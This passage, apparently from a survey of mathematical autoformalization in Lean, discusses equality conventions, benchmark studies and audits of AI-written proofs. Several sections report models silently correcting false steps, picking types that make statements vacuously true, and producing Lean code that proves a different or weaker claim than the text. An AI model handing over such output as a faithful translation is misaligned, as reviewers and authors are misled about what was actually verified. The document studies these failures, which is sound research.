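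Buzzard doesn't think these habits hide errors in algebraic geometry. Some authors state their convention openly. James Milne, for example, says in his 1980 textbook on étale cohomology that "=" stands for a canonical isomorphism, though a reader still has to know which one.

### Univalent foundations

Vladimir Voevodsky proposed foundations in which isomorphic structures are equal. In these univalent foundations, a proof of A = B specifies how the elements of A match those of B. The univalence axiom says that the equalities between two types correspond exactly to the equivalences between them, which for sets are the one-to-one correspondences. The equalities between two rings correspond to the ring isomorphisms between them. So ℤ[1/2][1/3] = ℤ[1/6] is a theorem, and there is exactly one equality between these rings because there is exactly one isomorphism between them.

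Substituting one isomorphic object for another is safe in these foundations because they can't express statements that would distinguish isomorphic rings, such as "every element is a set of pairs of integers". In the talk slides *Grothendieck's approach to equality*, Buzzard describes this as a trade-off in which these foundations have more equalities than set theory but can express fewer statements.

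Lean can't add the univalence axiom without contradiction, because all proofs of the same equation are equal in Lean's logic. Consider the type with the two elements *true* and *false*. It has two one-to-one correspondences with itself, one that changes nothing and one that swaps the elements. Univalence turns them into two proofs that the type equals itself. Moving *true* along the first proof gives *true*, and along the second gives *false*. Since Lean treats the two proofs as equal, *true* would equal *false*.

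Univalence also saves less work than one might expect. Buzzard and colleagues concluded that most of the work on the gluing lemma would have remained even with univalence. Substituting one ring for the other makes the rings match, but one still has to show that the maps between them match.

Eckl (2026), in *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, is more sympathetic to univalent foundations but agrees on this point, using two versions of the natural numbers as an example. The usual version, built by repeatedly adding 1, is convenient for proving laws, and the binary version is convenient for calculating. As sets they are equal in infinitely many ways, most of which match some numbers in one version with different numbers in the other. To use a law from one version in a calculation with the other, one needs the equality that preserves addition and multiplication, and to get it one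 must construct the isomorphism by hand. Even then, ordinary univalent systems don't convert between the versions automatically, because they assume univalence as an axiom, with no rule for computing. Cubical type theory, a newer variant, proves univalence and provides such a rule.

For Eckl, the main benefit of univalent foundations is how they handle choices. If the maps that depend on a sign are part of the object, the versions with different signs are still equal, by a unique equality. A proof can then use either version without a separate check that the choice doesn't matter. This seems a real advantage for someone writing proofs, but a translator still has to work out which equality an author meant by "equal".

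### Translating "identify A with B"

To formalize the instruction "identify the complex numbers with the plane", the translator first has to choose a map. The usual one sends x + iy to (x, y). Sending x + iy to (x, −y) is also an isomorphism for addition, but that map turns counterclockwise rotations into clockwise ones.

The next decision depends on what the text does afterwards. If the translator uses Lean's `ℝ × ℝ` for the plane, the usual map preserves some structures and not others:

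| Structure | Complex numbers | `ℝ × ℝ` in Lean | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1 + 2i) + (3 + i) = 4 + 3i | (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3) | yes |
| Convergence | both coordinates converge | both coordinates converge | yes |
| Distance from 0 | 5 for 3 + 4i | 4 for (3, 4) | no |
| Multiplication | i · i = −1 | (0, 1) · (0, 1) = (0, 1) | no |

Lean reports no error in the last two rows because `ℝ × ℝ` has its own distance and multiplication. If the text later multiplies points of the plane, the translator has to either keep the complex numbers or write the map wherever the text switches between `ℂ` and `ℝ × ℝ`.

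The translator also has to decide how general the theorem should be. A theorem about one construction of ℤ[1/6] may be a correct translation of the author's sentence and still not apply to ℤ[1/2][1/3], where the author uses it later. The sentence alone doesn't show where the theorem will be used, so the translator has to read ahead.

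## How well do language models fill in what a text leaves out?

Language models sometimes leave out a condition that a human reader would keep in mind. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1. One step of the solution is that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. This holds because each root x satisfies x³ = 1 − 3x and the roots add up to 0. Herald, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned this step into the claim that the cubes of any three complex numbers with product 1 add up to 3.

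The product of the roots is 1, but other numbers have that product too. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 are a counterexample, since their cubes add up to −1.

The cubic may not have been included in Herald's input. The benchmark presents each step with the earlier steps it depends on, but the instructions for cutting solutions into steps were to leave out the original problem. If the cubic appeared only in the original problem, a human reader given the same text couldn't have recovered it either. A wrong translation therefore doesn't show by itself whether the model failed to use the information it had or lacked the information it needed.

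### Silent correction

FaithformBench, from August 2026, tests whether translation preserves truth and falsehood. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from 1,179 solutions that human experts had found free of errors. The solutions ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to alter each step so that it was false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation.

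If the prover refutes the translation of a true step, as it did with Herald's statement, the model has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a false step, the model has changed the step's meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. Lean checks these proofs, so a false alarm would come mainly from an altered step that is still true. Three language models acting as judges rated an average of 97.8% of the alterations effective. The test misses any mistranslation that leaves the truth value unchanged.

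Four of the models, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, are small and specially trained for this task, and all four often corrected false steps silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating true steps, and on the three harder sets of problems it also made the most silent corrections. The four general-purpose models made fewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall failure rates than Goedel on every set. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, since the general-purpose models had explicit instructions not to correct errors, with examples of false statements translated faithfully.

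Some silent corrections depend on the type of a number, which informal texts often leave unstated. In one problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 45. Kimina declared x a real number when the step gave the correct value, 45, but a natural number when the step gave 51. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the second theorem was vacuously true.

When formalizing the false equation 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) in Lean, Qwen Plus declared n a natural number. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so at n = 0 the two sides, 1/4 and 1/6, both become 0. The same happens for every other n, so Lean accepts a proof of the equation.

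### Altered and incomplete proofs

A whole proof gives a model more context, but also more to rely on besides the text itself. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested seven models in June 2026 on 744 problems with informal proofs, taken from MATH-500 and miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems. Four of the models are provers that normally start from a formal statement. The others are Gemini 3.1 Pro and two systems built to translate proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow.

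Rewording problems without changing the mathematics changed how often models got both the statement and the proof right. On the original miniF2F texts, ProofBridge succeeded on 21.3% of problems and Gemini on 17.2%. After two language models paraphrased the texts in four styles, Gemini did better than ProofBridge in all four. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose from 1.2% on the original texts to 12.7% in one style.

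Gui and colleagues then made single changes to the proofs, such as turning "2x = 14" into "2x = 16" or "≤" into "≥". They also deleted the justification of a step while keeping its conclusion. A language model judged whether each translation reflected the change. The table shows the percentage of translations that did on miniF2F, among those the judge could classify.

| Model | Kept the changed number | Kept the changed symbol | Left the deleted justification out |
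|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3 | 3.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3 | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 7.9 | 25.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 2.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 |

Most models restored the original number or symbol. Even ProofBridge, given a proof with the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², wrote 4 = 2² in Lean. The models followed changes in the theorem's statement more often, but Gemini still restored the original in most cases. These are well-known public problems, so Gemini may have remembered them. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which discourages a model from writing a false step.

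The last column is closest to ordinary omissions. Gui and colleagues count it as a failure when a model supplies a missing justification, because they want translation to expose gaps in a proof. Someone who only wants the theorem proved would count it as a success, and human readers fill such gaps all the time. The judge classified outputs whether or not Lean accepted them, so the high rates of filling in show that the models try to supply missing reasoning, but not how often they get it right.

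### Rewriting the miniF2F problems

The most direct evidence on unclear statements comes from a November 2025 revision of miniF2F, a benchmark that pairs 488 informal problems with Lean statements. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the informal and Lean versions of more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of these had been unprovable. In another 81 problems, they called the Lean statement excessively simplified because it was so much easier than the informal one.

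An olympiad problem from 1960 shows how an unstated domain can cause trouble. It asks for which x

4x² / (1 − √(2x + 1))² < 2x + 9.

The answer is every x from −1/2 up to but not including 45/8, except 0. Contestants know that the root and the fraction must be defined, so 2x + 1 can't be negative and x can't be 0. Lean gives undefined expressions default values, which make the inequality true for some other numbers too. At x = −1, Lean evaluates √(−1) as 0, and the inequality becomes 4 < 7.

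OpenAI's o4-mini added both conditions on its own when translating the original text. Herald omitted them and also got the answer wrong. Herald and Kimina both produced correct translations from the revised text, which states both conditions and the answer.

Adding such conditions isn't always necessary. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

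which is 13. The original Lean statement had three extra hypotheses, that no denominator is 0. The revised one leaves them out, because they aren't in the competition text and the theorem is true without them. If one of the denominators is 0, Lean sets that fraction to 0, but the other two fractions don't cancel, so no false solution appears. A translator has to do this calculation to know whether the condition matters.

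Another problem became unprovable because Mathlib's cube root differs from the one taught in school. The problem assumes that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. In school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but in Mathlib (−8)^(1/3) is 1, because Mathlib takes the real part of a complex root. For any negative r, the result is half the cube root of |r|, so r = −(3 + √5)³, about −143.6, satisfies the assumption even though r³ + 1/r³ is negative. The revised Lean statement explicitly defines the cube root taught in school.

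The revision also restored the ambient space in a problem that asks for the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The answer is √10. The original Lean statement used four real numbers and wrote out the distance formula. Ospanov and colleagues considered this excessively simplified, so the new version uses two points of `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` and asks for `dist A B`. If the points were in `ℝ × ℝ`, `dist A B` would be √5, because distance there is the larger of the two coordinate differences, and both are √5. The older statement seems just as faithful, and readers can see which distance it uses.

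#### An ellipsis made explicit

The problem `mathd_algebra_31` shows how much the wording can matter. Its original text is

√(x + √(x + √(x + √(x + …)))) = 9, find x. Show that it is 72.

The dots in the nested root stand for a limit that the text doesn't define. Herald wrote four nested roots and put 9 in place of the rest. Kimina also tried to write out the nested roots and failed. The original Lean statement in miniF2F also had a mistake, since its conclusion was 9 = √(x + 9) instead of x = 72.

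In the revised text, a sequence u satisfies u(n + 1) = √(x + u(n)) for every n and tends to 9, and the problem is to find x. Kimina translated this version correctly. Its Lean theorem takes a nonnegative real number x and a function u from the natural numbers to the real numbers, assumes the rule for u and the limit, and concludes that x is 72.

Herald still failed on the new text. That text describes this Lean statement almost line by line, so the revisers had already interpreted the original. Kimina succeeded with the new text, so it could express a limit in Lean. Its earlier failure shows that it didn't interpret the dots in the original as a limit.

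#### The effect on success rates

Across the whole benchmark, rewriting the texts helped one model and hurt two. Lean experts checked every translation by hand. The table shows the percentage they accepted for the original texts and for the revised version that includes the answers.

| Model | Test set, original | Test set, revised | Validation set, original | Validation set, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
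| Herald | 55.3 | 51.6 | 59.4 | 48.0 |
| Kimina | 88.1 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| o4-mini | 46.3 | 51.6 | 47.1 | 52.5 |

Ospanov and colleagues suspect that Herald and Kimina were trained on the original benchmark. The revised texts also often contain more to translate, which makes the task harder but clearer. Each set has 244 problems, so o4-mini's gain on the test set is about 13 problems.

The revision had a larger effect on pipelines that translate a problem and then prove it. With Kimina as translator and Goedel-V2 as prover, the share of test problems with a correct proof of the intended theorem rose from 49.2% to 69.7%. (The abstract gives 40% and 70%, but the 40% matches the results of a different prover.) If proofs of oversimplified problems also count, the pair scored 77.5% before the revision and 74.2% after. So the pair proved about as many theorems as before, but more of them were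 the intended ones.

A third version of the benchmark restores the original competition wording, where contestants must find the answer or choose it from a list, so a faithful Lean statement must leave the answer open. With up to 128 attempts per problem, Kimina translated 91.0% of the test problems correctly when the text included the answer and 75.4% in the competition version. Models often work out the answer and put it in the theorem, which makes the problem easier than the one in the text.

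### Which failures come from missing information?

A model can fail because its Lean code is faulty, because the library lacks a definition, or because the text leaves something out. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these causes. In June 2026 they asked six systems to formalize only the statements in Lean for all 1,966 exercises from *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by David Dummit and Richard Foote. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each output, including those Lean had rejected, matched the exercise.

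| System | Lean accepts at least part of the output (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, one attempt | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, one attempt | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, one attempt | 11.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, one attempt | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5, repeated attempts | 95.5 | 51.2 |

Codex is a coding agent that receives Lean's error messages and tries again. It uses the same model as the system in the first row, so comparing the two shows roughly what error messages can fix. Lean's acceptance rate more than doubled, but the share of faithful statements rose by only six points. Lee and colleagues caution that they haven't calibrated the judge against experts, so these figures are better suited to comparing systems than to measuring absolute rates.

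The two most common errors in the single attempts were names that don't exist in Mathlib and structures that Lean couldn't find, with over a thousand cases of each. A statement that multiplies elements of G without declaring G a group causes the second error. The error message shows that something is missing, and an agent can read it and add the missing structure. Lean gives no such warning when a model omits the assumption that G is finite.

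For 60 exercises, no system produced anything that Lean accepted. Most of these exercises are in the advanced chapters, and Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to definitions that Mathlib lacks, which led the models to guess names. Many of Codex's other failures came from changes to Mathlib after the model was trained.

Missing context may explain some of the unfaithful statements, because the systems received each exercise without the surrounding section of the book. For the published dataset, a contributor adds any notation and assumptions from that section before mathematicians check the exercise. Lee and colleagues don't report how the systems perform on these fuller texts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

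Ospanov and colleagues classified the failures on the miniF2F test set by hand. The table lists their main categories. Each figure is a percentage of that model's failures, and a dash means they list no such category.

| Failure | Herald | Kimina | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean rejects the code | 7.5 | 28.6 | 80.4 |
| Wrong, missing or incomplete statement | 17.5 | 57.1 | 6.5 |
| Wrong type | 16.3 | – | – |
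| Maximum or minimum formalized wrongly | 16.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Incomplete assumptions | 12.5 | – | 2.2 |
| Added assumptions | 3.8 | 7.1 | – |

The general-purpose model failed mostly because of faulty Lean code, and Herald mostly because its statements got the meaning wrong. Wrong types and incomplete assumptions are the error categories closest to what authors leave unsaid, and together they make up over a quarter of Herald's failures. But a model can also omit an assumption that the text states, and the classification doesn't separate those errors from failures to supply an unstated one. A cleaner experiment would remove one hypothesis from an otherwise complete statement and count how often a model restores it.

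Tests that also require a proof hide some of these omissions. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. The best system was Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding agent Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of tools for searching Mathlib and checking proofs. Lean accepted its statement and proof for 110 problems (61.8%), but the statement matched the intended theorem for only 20 problems (11.2%).

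Another 20 of the 110 followed from the intended theorem but didn't imply it, so they had extra assumptions or lacked part of the conclusion. Only 5 implied the intended theorem without following from it, as happens when an assumption is missing. For the remaining 65, the checks established neither implication. The count of 5 is weak evidence of how often models forget a condition, because a theorem that is false without the condition can't be among the 110.

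As with Codex, better tools raised the share of outputs that Lean accepted more than the share that matched the intended theorem. Without Numina-Lean-Agent, these rates were 20.2% and 2.8%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises with short statements, Han and colleagues found that the two rates differed by only 2.1 points on average across 16 models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 94.9% for acceptance and 93.7% for correct meaning. Most of these exercises have a single conclusion and need no new definitions. They have also been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them before.

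### When the text spells everything out

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) explains that translating Lean into ordinary language is easier than the reverse because a formal statement contains every hypothesis, type and quantifier, and a writer only has to put them into words. An informal theorem may leave out that a ring is commutative or a set is nonempty. A model translating it into Lean has to recover the missing condition and "can guess wrong with no signal that it did". Errors in translating from Lean are mostly omissions or loose paraphrases, which comparing the two texts can reveal.

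Their own test, from October 2026, leaves little for a model to guess. Of its 771 theorems, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the informal versions of the Mizar theorems, with instructions to include the definitions and enough detail to reconstruct the formal proof. Half of the statements are at least 283 words long. If models failed mainly because texts leave things out, they should do well on this test.

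The table shows the percentage of theorems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded. Two language models judged the meaning. AIProver is a smaller model that Jana and colleagues trained for Lean, and the larger models can call it.

| System | Lean accepts the code | Correct meaning and complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single answer | 89.4 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 92.2 | 41.9 |
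| the same with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0 | 72.5 |
| the same with AIProver | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, single answer | 63.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| the same with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0 | 44.5 |
| the same with AIProver | 98.7 | 62.4 |

Unfinished proofs explain almost none of the gap between the columns. Allowing them leaves Claude Code at 41.9% and raises Codex only to 34.6%. So even with detailed texts, both agents on their own usually got the meaning wrong, and unstated conventions can't be the main reason.

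Missing library definitions are a more likely cause. Mathlib contains the foundations of these theorems but often lacks the concepts they are about, so a model has to write its own definitions, any of which can be wrong. Claude Code with Opus 5 succeeded on 54.5% of the problems in algebra and 57.0% in number theory, but only 33.3% in logic and related fields, which include bounded arithmetic. The difference fits this explanation, although these fields may also be harder in other ways.

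Newer models score much higher on this test. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.8% and Opus 5 scored 41.9%. In Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 22.8% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 34.1%. The results for GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 on the other benchmarks therefore probably understate what current models can do. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5, which was used in the audits that found missing hypotheses in *Annals* papers.

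## How often do existing formalizations say something other than the text they accompany?

Published mismatch rates range from a few percent to more than half, mainly because auditors count different things. A program that searches for false statements finds far fewer faults than experts who compare each statement with its source. Experts who made this comparison for the competition benchmark miniF2F corrected over 300 of its 488 Lean statements. Formalizations of whole papers may also prove only part of the paper or use a different argument.

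Unstated conventions explain some of these mismatches, especially in benchmarks, where a problem can leave out a condition and Lean then uses a default value. These conventions had little to do with the best-known disputes about AI-written proofs in 2026.

An extra hypothesis in the formal version is not always a fault. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) includes an audit procedure for a Lean project on quantum complexity theory. The procedure classifies a formal statement as unfaithful if it has hypotheses the paper lacks, changed quantifiers or a weaker conclusion. It has a separate category, "boundary condition", for extra hypotheses that a correct formal version seems to need. The condition n ≥ 3 in the Lean version of Bhargava's theorem would belong in that category, although an audit that treated every extra hypothesis as an error would flag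 it.

### Open problems and benchmarks

Formal Conjectures is Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, mostly of open problems. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2, 2026, it had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because one correction may cover several statements, one statement may need several corrections, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain. The AnnalsChallenge team had to fix 11 of its own 50 statements before release.

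A mistake in the statement of an open problem can survive for a long time, because nobody has a proof that would fail. AI provers now expose some of these mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Problem 124 because the formulation was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed before. The formal version of Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis. The formal version of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, which is a plain slip. The figure of 511 doesn't separate slips from missing conventions.

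The main study in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers five benchmarks in 13 versions. Its programs report a finding when, for example, a statement divides by something that they can't show to be nonzero. A finding is certified if there is also a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample. The programs reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified. These totals count some problems several times, because the versions overlap. The table shows some of the versions.

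| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, revised, competition wording | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

About 70% of all findings concern division by zero, subtraction of natural numbers, rounding in whole-number division, or functions such as the square root outside their usual domain. Unstated conditions matter most in Lean in these cases, but many of the findings are harmless. The revised miniF2F has 45 findings about division by zero, up from 14 in the early version. Part of the increase may come from the revisers' decision to delete unnecessary conditions, as they did for the 1990 competition problem with three fractions, because a checker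 that can't prove the denominators nonzero will still report such a theorem. On ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the findings.

The certified findings are more reliable. Half of them, 199, are uses of axioms in ProverBench, which are unrelated to conventions. Without these, every version has fewer than three certified findings per 100 problems. That is far fewer than the experts' corrections to miniF2F, because a search for counterexamples can't detect a statement that is true but easier than the informal problem.

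One fault in CombiBench comes from the unstated convention that a period is positive. The problem involves the least period N of a sequence, which the Lean version expressed by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was vacuously true.

In other cases the source itself is wrong. A ProverBench problem describes the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by setting u = y − 2x and giving the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, u is 1, and the printed formula would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it is not. The Lean version contains the same mistake and also omits the definition of u.

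*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also lists as missing a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. An exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that has only 0 in common with the kernel of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the study calls "required for the theorem to hold". By the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the kernel is a suitable U, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise.

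Faulty statements can move benchmark scores in either direction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports a test of two provers on 20 unprovable statements. Neither prover solved any of them, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, many of the original statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the scores.

### Papers whose code proves less

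*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Buzzard's post on Xena. DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI described 162 of the papers, about 22%, as machine-verified.

Buzzard estimates that the code for about 38 of 290 results (13%) does not state the main theorem. For example, the main theorem of a paper on Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in commutative algebra, covers every dimension and characteristic, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, not that it stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published its results before some of the formalizations were complete. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer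 (2026) suspected the same of the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates spaces to higher categories.

In these cases, the code covers less than the theorems stated in the papers, and no unstated conventions are involved. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually see this by comparing the statement in the paper with the one in the code, without reading any proofs. For many of the other results, nobody has yet made this comparison systematically, though Buzzard has no reason to expect failures.

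A more recent release has a similar gap. On December 4, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere as a smooth space. OpenAI disproved the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

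They also contain two different disproofs of the conjecture. One uses monopoles, a tool from physics, and has a Lean version. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. It has no Lean version, and Morrison (2026) jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a project to formalize it. The conjecture is false even if the second disproof is wrong, but that disproof and the infinite family so far rest only on the written argument.

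*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches between paper and code across publications from OpenAI, the company Axiom Math and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases the code used a different method from the paper, and sometimes it did not state the main theorem correctly. The audit shows that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but Cole doesn't say how many of the audited proofs were affected or what caused the errors.

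The group then built a system called HumanLean to produce more readable formalizations. It formalized nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of the system's formalizations had a mismatch, a sample of nine would contain none about one time in thirteen.

Authors can check formalizations of their own work more easily, since they know what they meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that formalizes papers with their authors' help, and reports results for the team's own work. In a paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed, so those statements had no essential gaps. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones, which were real errors that could not be repaired. The system also shows authors each Lean hypothesis and marks those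 that the paper leaves implicit, such as the ambient model.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

In September 2026, critics said that one of OpenAI's Lean-checked results, a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and their von Neumann algebras, was invalid.

The von Neumann algebra L(G) of a group G is an algebra of operators built from the translations of G. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups with four elements both have algebras isomorphic to ℂ⁴, the lists of four complex numbers with multiplication entry by entry. Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this cannot happen for groups with two properties. The first, called ICC, is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second is a kind of rigidity called property (T). Roughly, if a group with this property acts on a Hilbert space and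 barely moves some unit vector, then it fixes some nonzero vector.

OpenAI announced an infinite family of counterexamples on August 1. Zhou (2026) explains how they work in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Each group combines a commutative group D with a group H that acts on D. The Fourier transform replaces D with a space of functions on its dual, so the group's von Neumann algebra depends only on the measure on the dual and how H moves its points. The addition in D no longer matters, so different groups can have the same algebra, just as the two four-element groups both have the group algebra ℂ⁴.

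Both groups in OpenAI's basic pair have the same H. Adding any element of D to itself gives 0 in the first group, but D has elements of order four in the second. The identity is the only element of finite order in H, so every element of finite order in the combined group comes from D. Only the second group therefore has elements of order four, and the two groups can't be isomorphic.

In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a paper on PhilArchive, a philosophy repository, which called the disproof invalid. The paper traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, reported "two independent paths to failure", and concluded that the conjecture remained open. It included Lean proofs of both objections, which compiled without gaps. Unless the kernel has a bug, Lean can't accept both that a group has a property and that the same group lacks it. If the paper's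 proofs contradicted OpenAI's, at least one side had formalized something other than what it described.

Zhou had constructed a different counterexample to the conjecture by July 27, independently of OpenAI and with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's two groups have the same D and H and differ only in how H acts.

A third counterexample makes property (T) especially easy to check. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, starts with a textbook example of a group with property (T). Each element of the group consists of four integers and a symplectic 4 × 4 integer matrix. The second group shares a subgroup with the first that has finite index in both. Property (T) passes from a group to its finite-index subgroups and back, so the second group has it too.

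This settles the question Connes asked, but it doesn't answer the objections to OpenAI's code one by one. Zhou's paper describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), but it predates the objections. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, credits OpenAI's groups with disproving the conjecture. The critics had attacked the construction itself, so the dispute wasn't about an unstated convention.

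Zhou used Lean only for selected parts of the argument, and says so. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional formalization" of Zhou's counterexample. The label indicates that the formal theorem depends on assumptions that the code doesn't prove.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. Hales (2026) lists the result among formalized theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that Lean has verified the theorem, but they found that the Lean code and OpenAI's written proof use different arguments in places.

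They first show with a small example how this can happen. The claim is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

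#### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about a smooth function F of two variables that is periodic in both and has average 0. The lemma concerns the equation

(√2 − 1) · ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

where φ is also periodic with average 0. It bounds the derivatives of φ in terms of the derivatives of F. In the paper, a bound on the derivatives of φ up to order m requires the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires order m + 5.

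The paper's number comes from the following count:

1. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−m−4).
2. To solve the equation, one divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Since √2 is irrational, this number is 0 only for k = (0, 0), but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03. The paper shows that the division costs at most one factor of 1 + |k|, up to a constant.
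3. Taking m derivatives costs m more factors, which leaves (1 + |k|)^(−3).
4. The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin is proportional to r. The sum over all pairs therefore behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite.

With only three extra derivatives, the last sum would behave like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so four is the fewest that works in this argument. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the fourth power instead of the third, which makes the sum converge more easily but requires another derivative.

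The count seems right, so the paper's lemma is probably correct, but Lean hasn't checked it. The Lean version is weaker because it requires F to have a fifth derivative, though F always has one here because it is infinitely differentiable. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several other theorems in the code.

#### A different bound on the pressure

The second example comes from a part of the paper that proves that two solutions must be the same. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The function χ_R is 1 up to distance R from the origin and falls smoothly to 0 farther out. Both texts bound the integral of π w · ∇χ_R, but not by the same expression:

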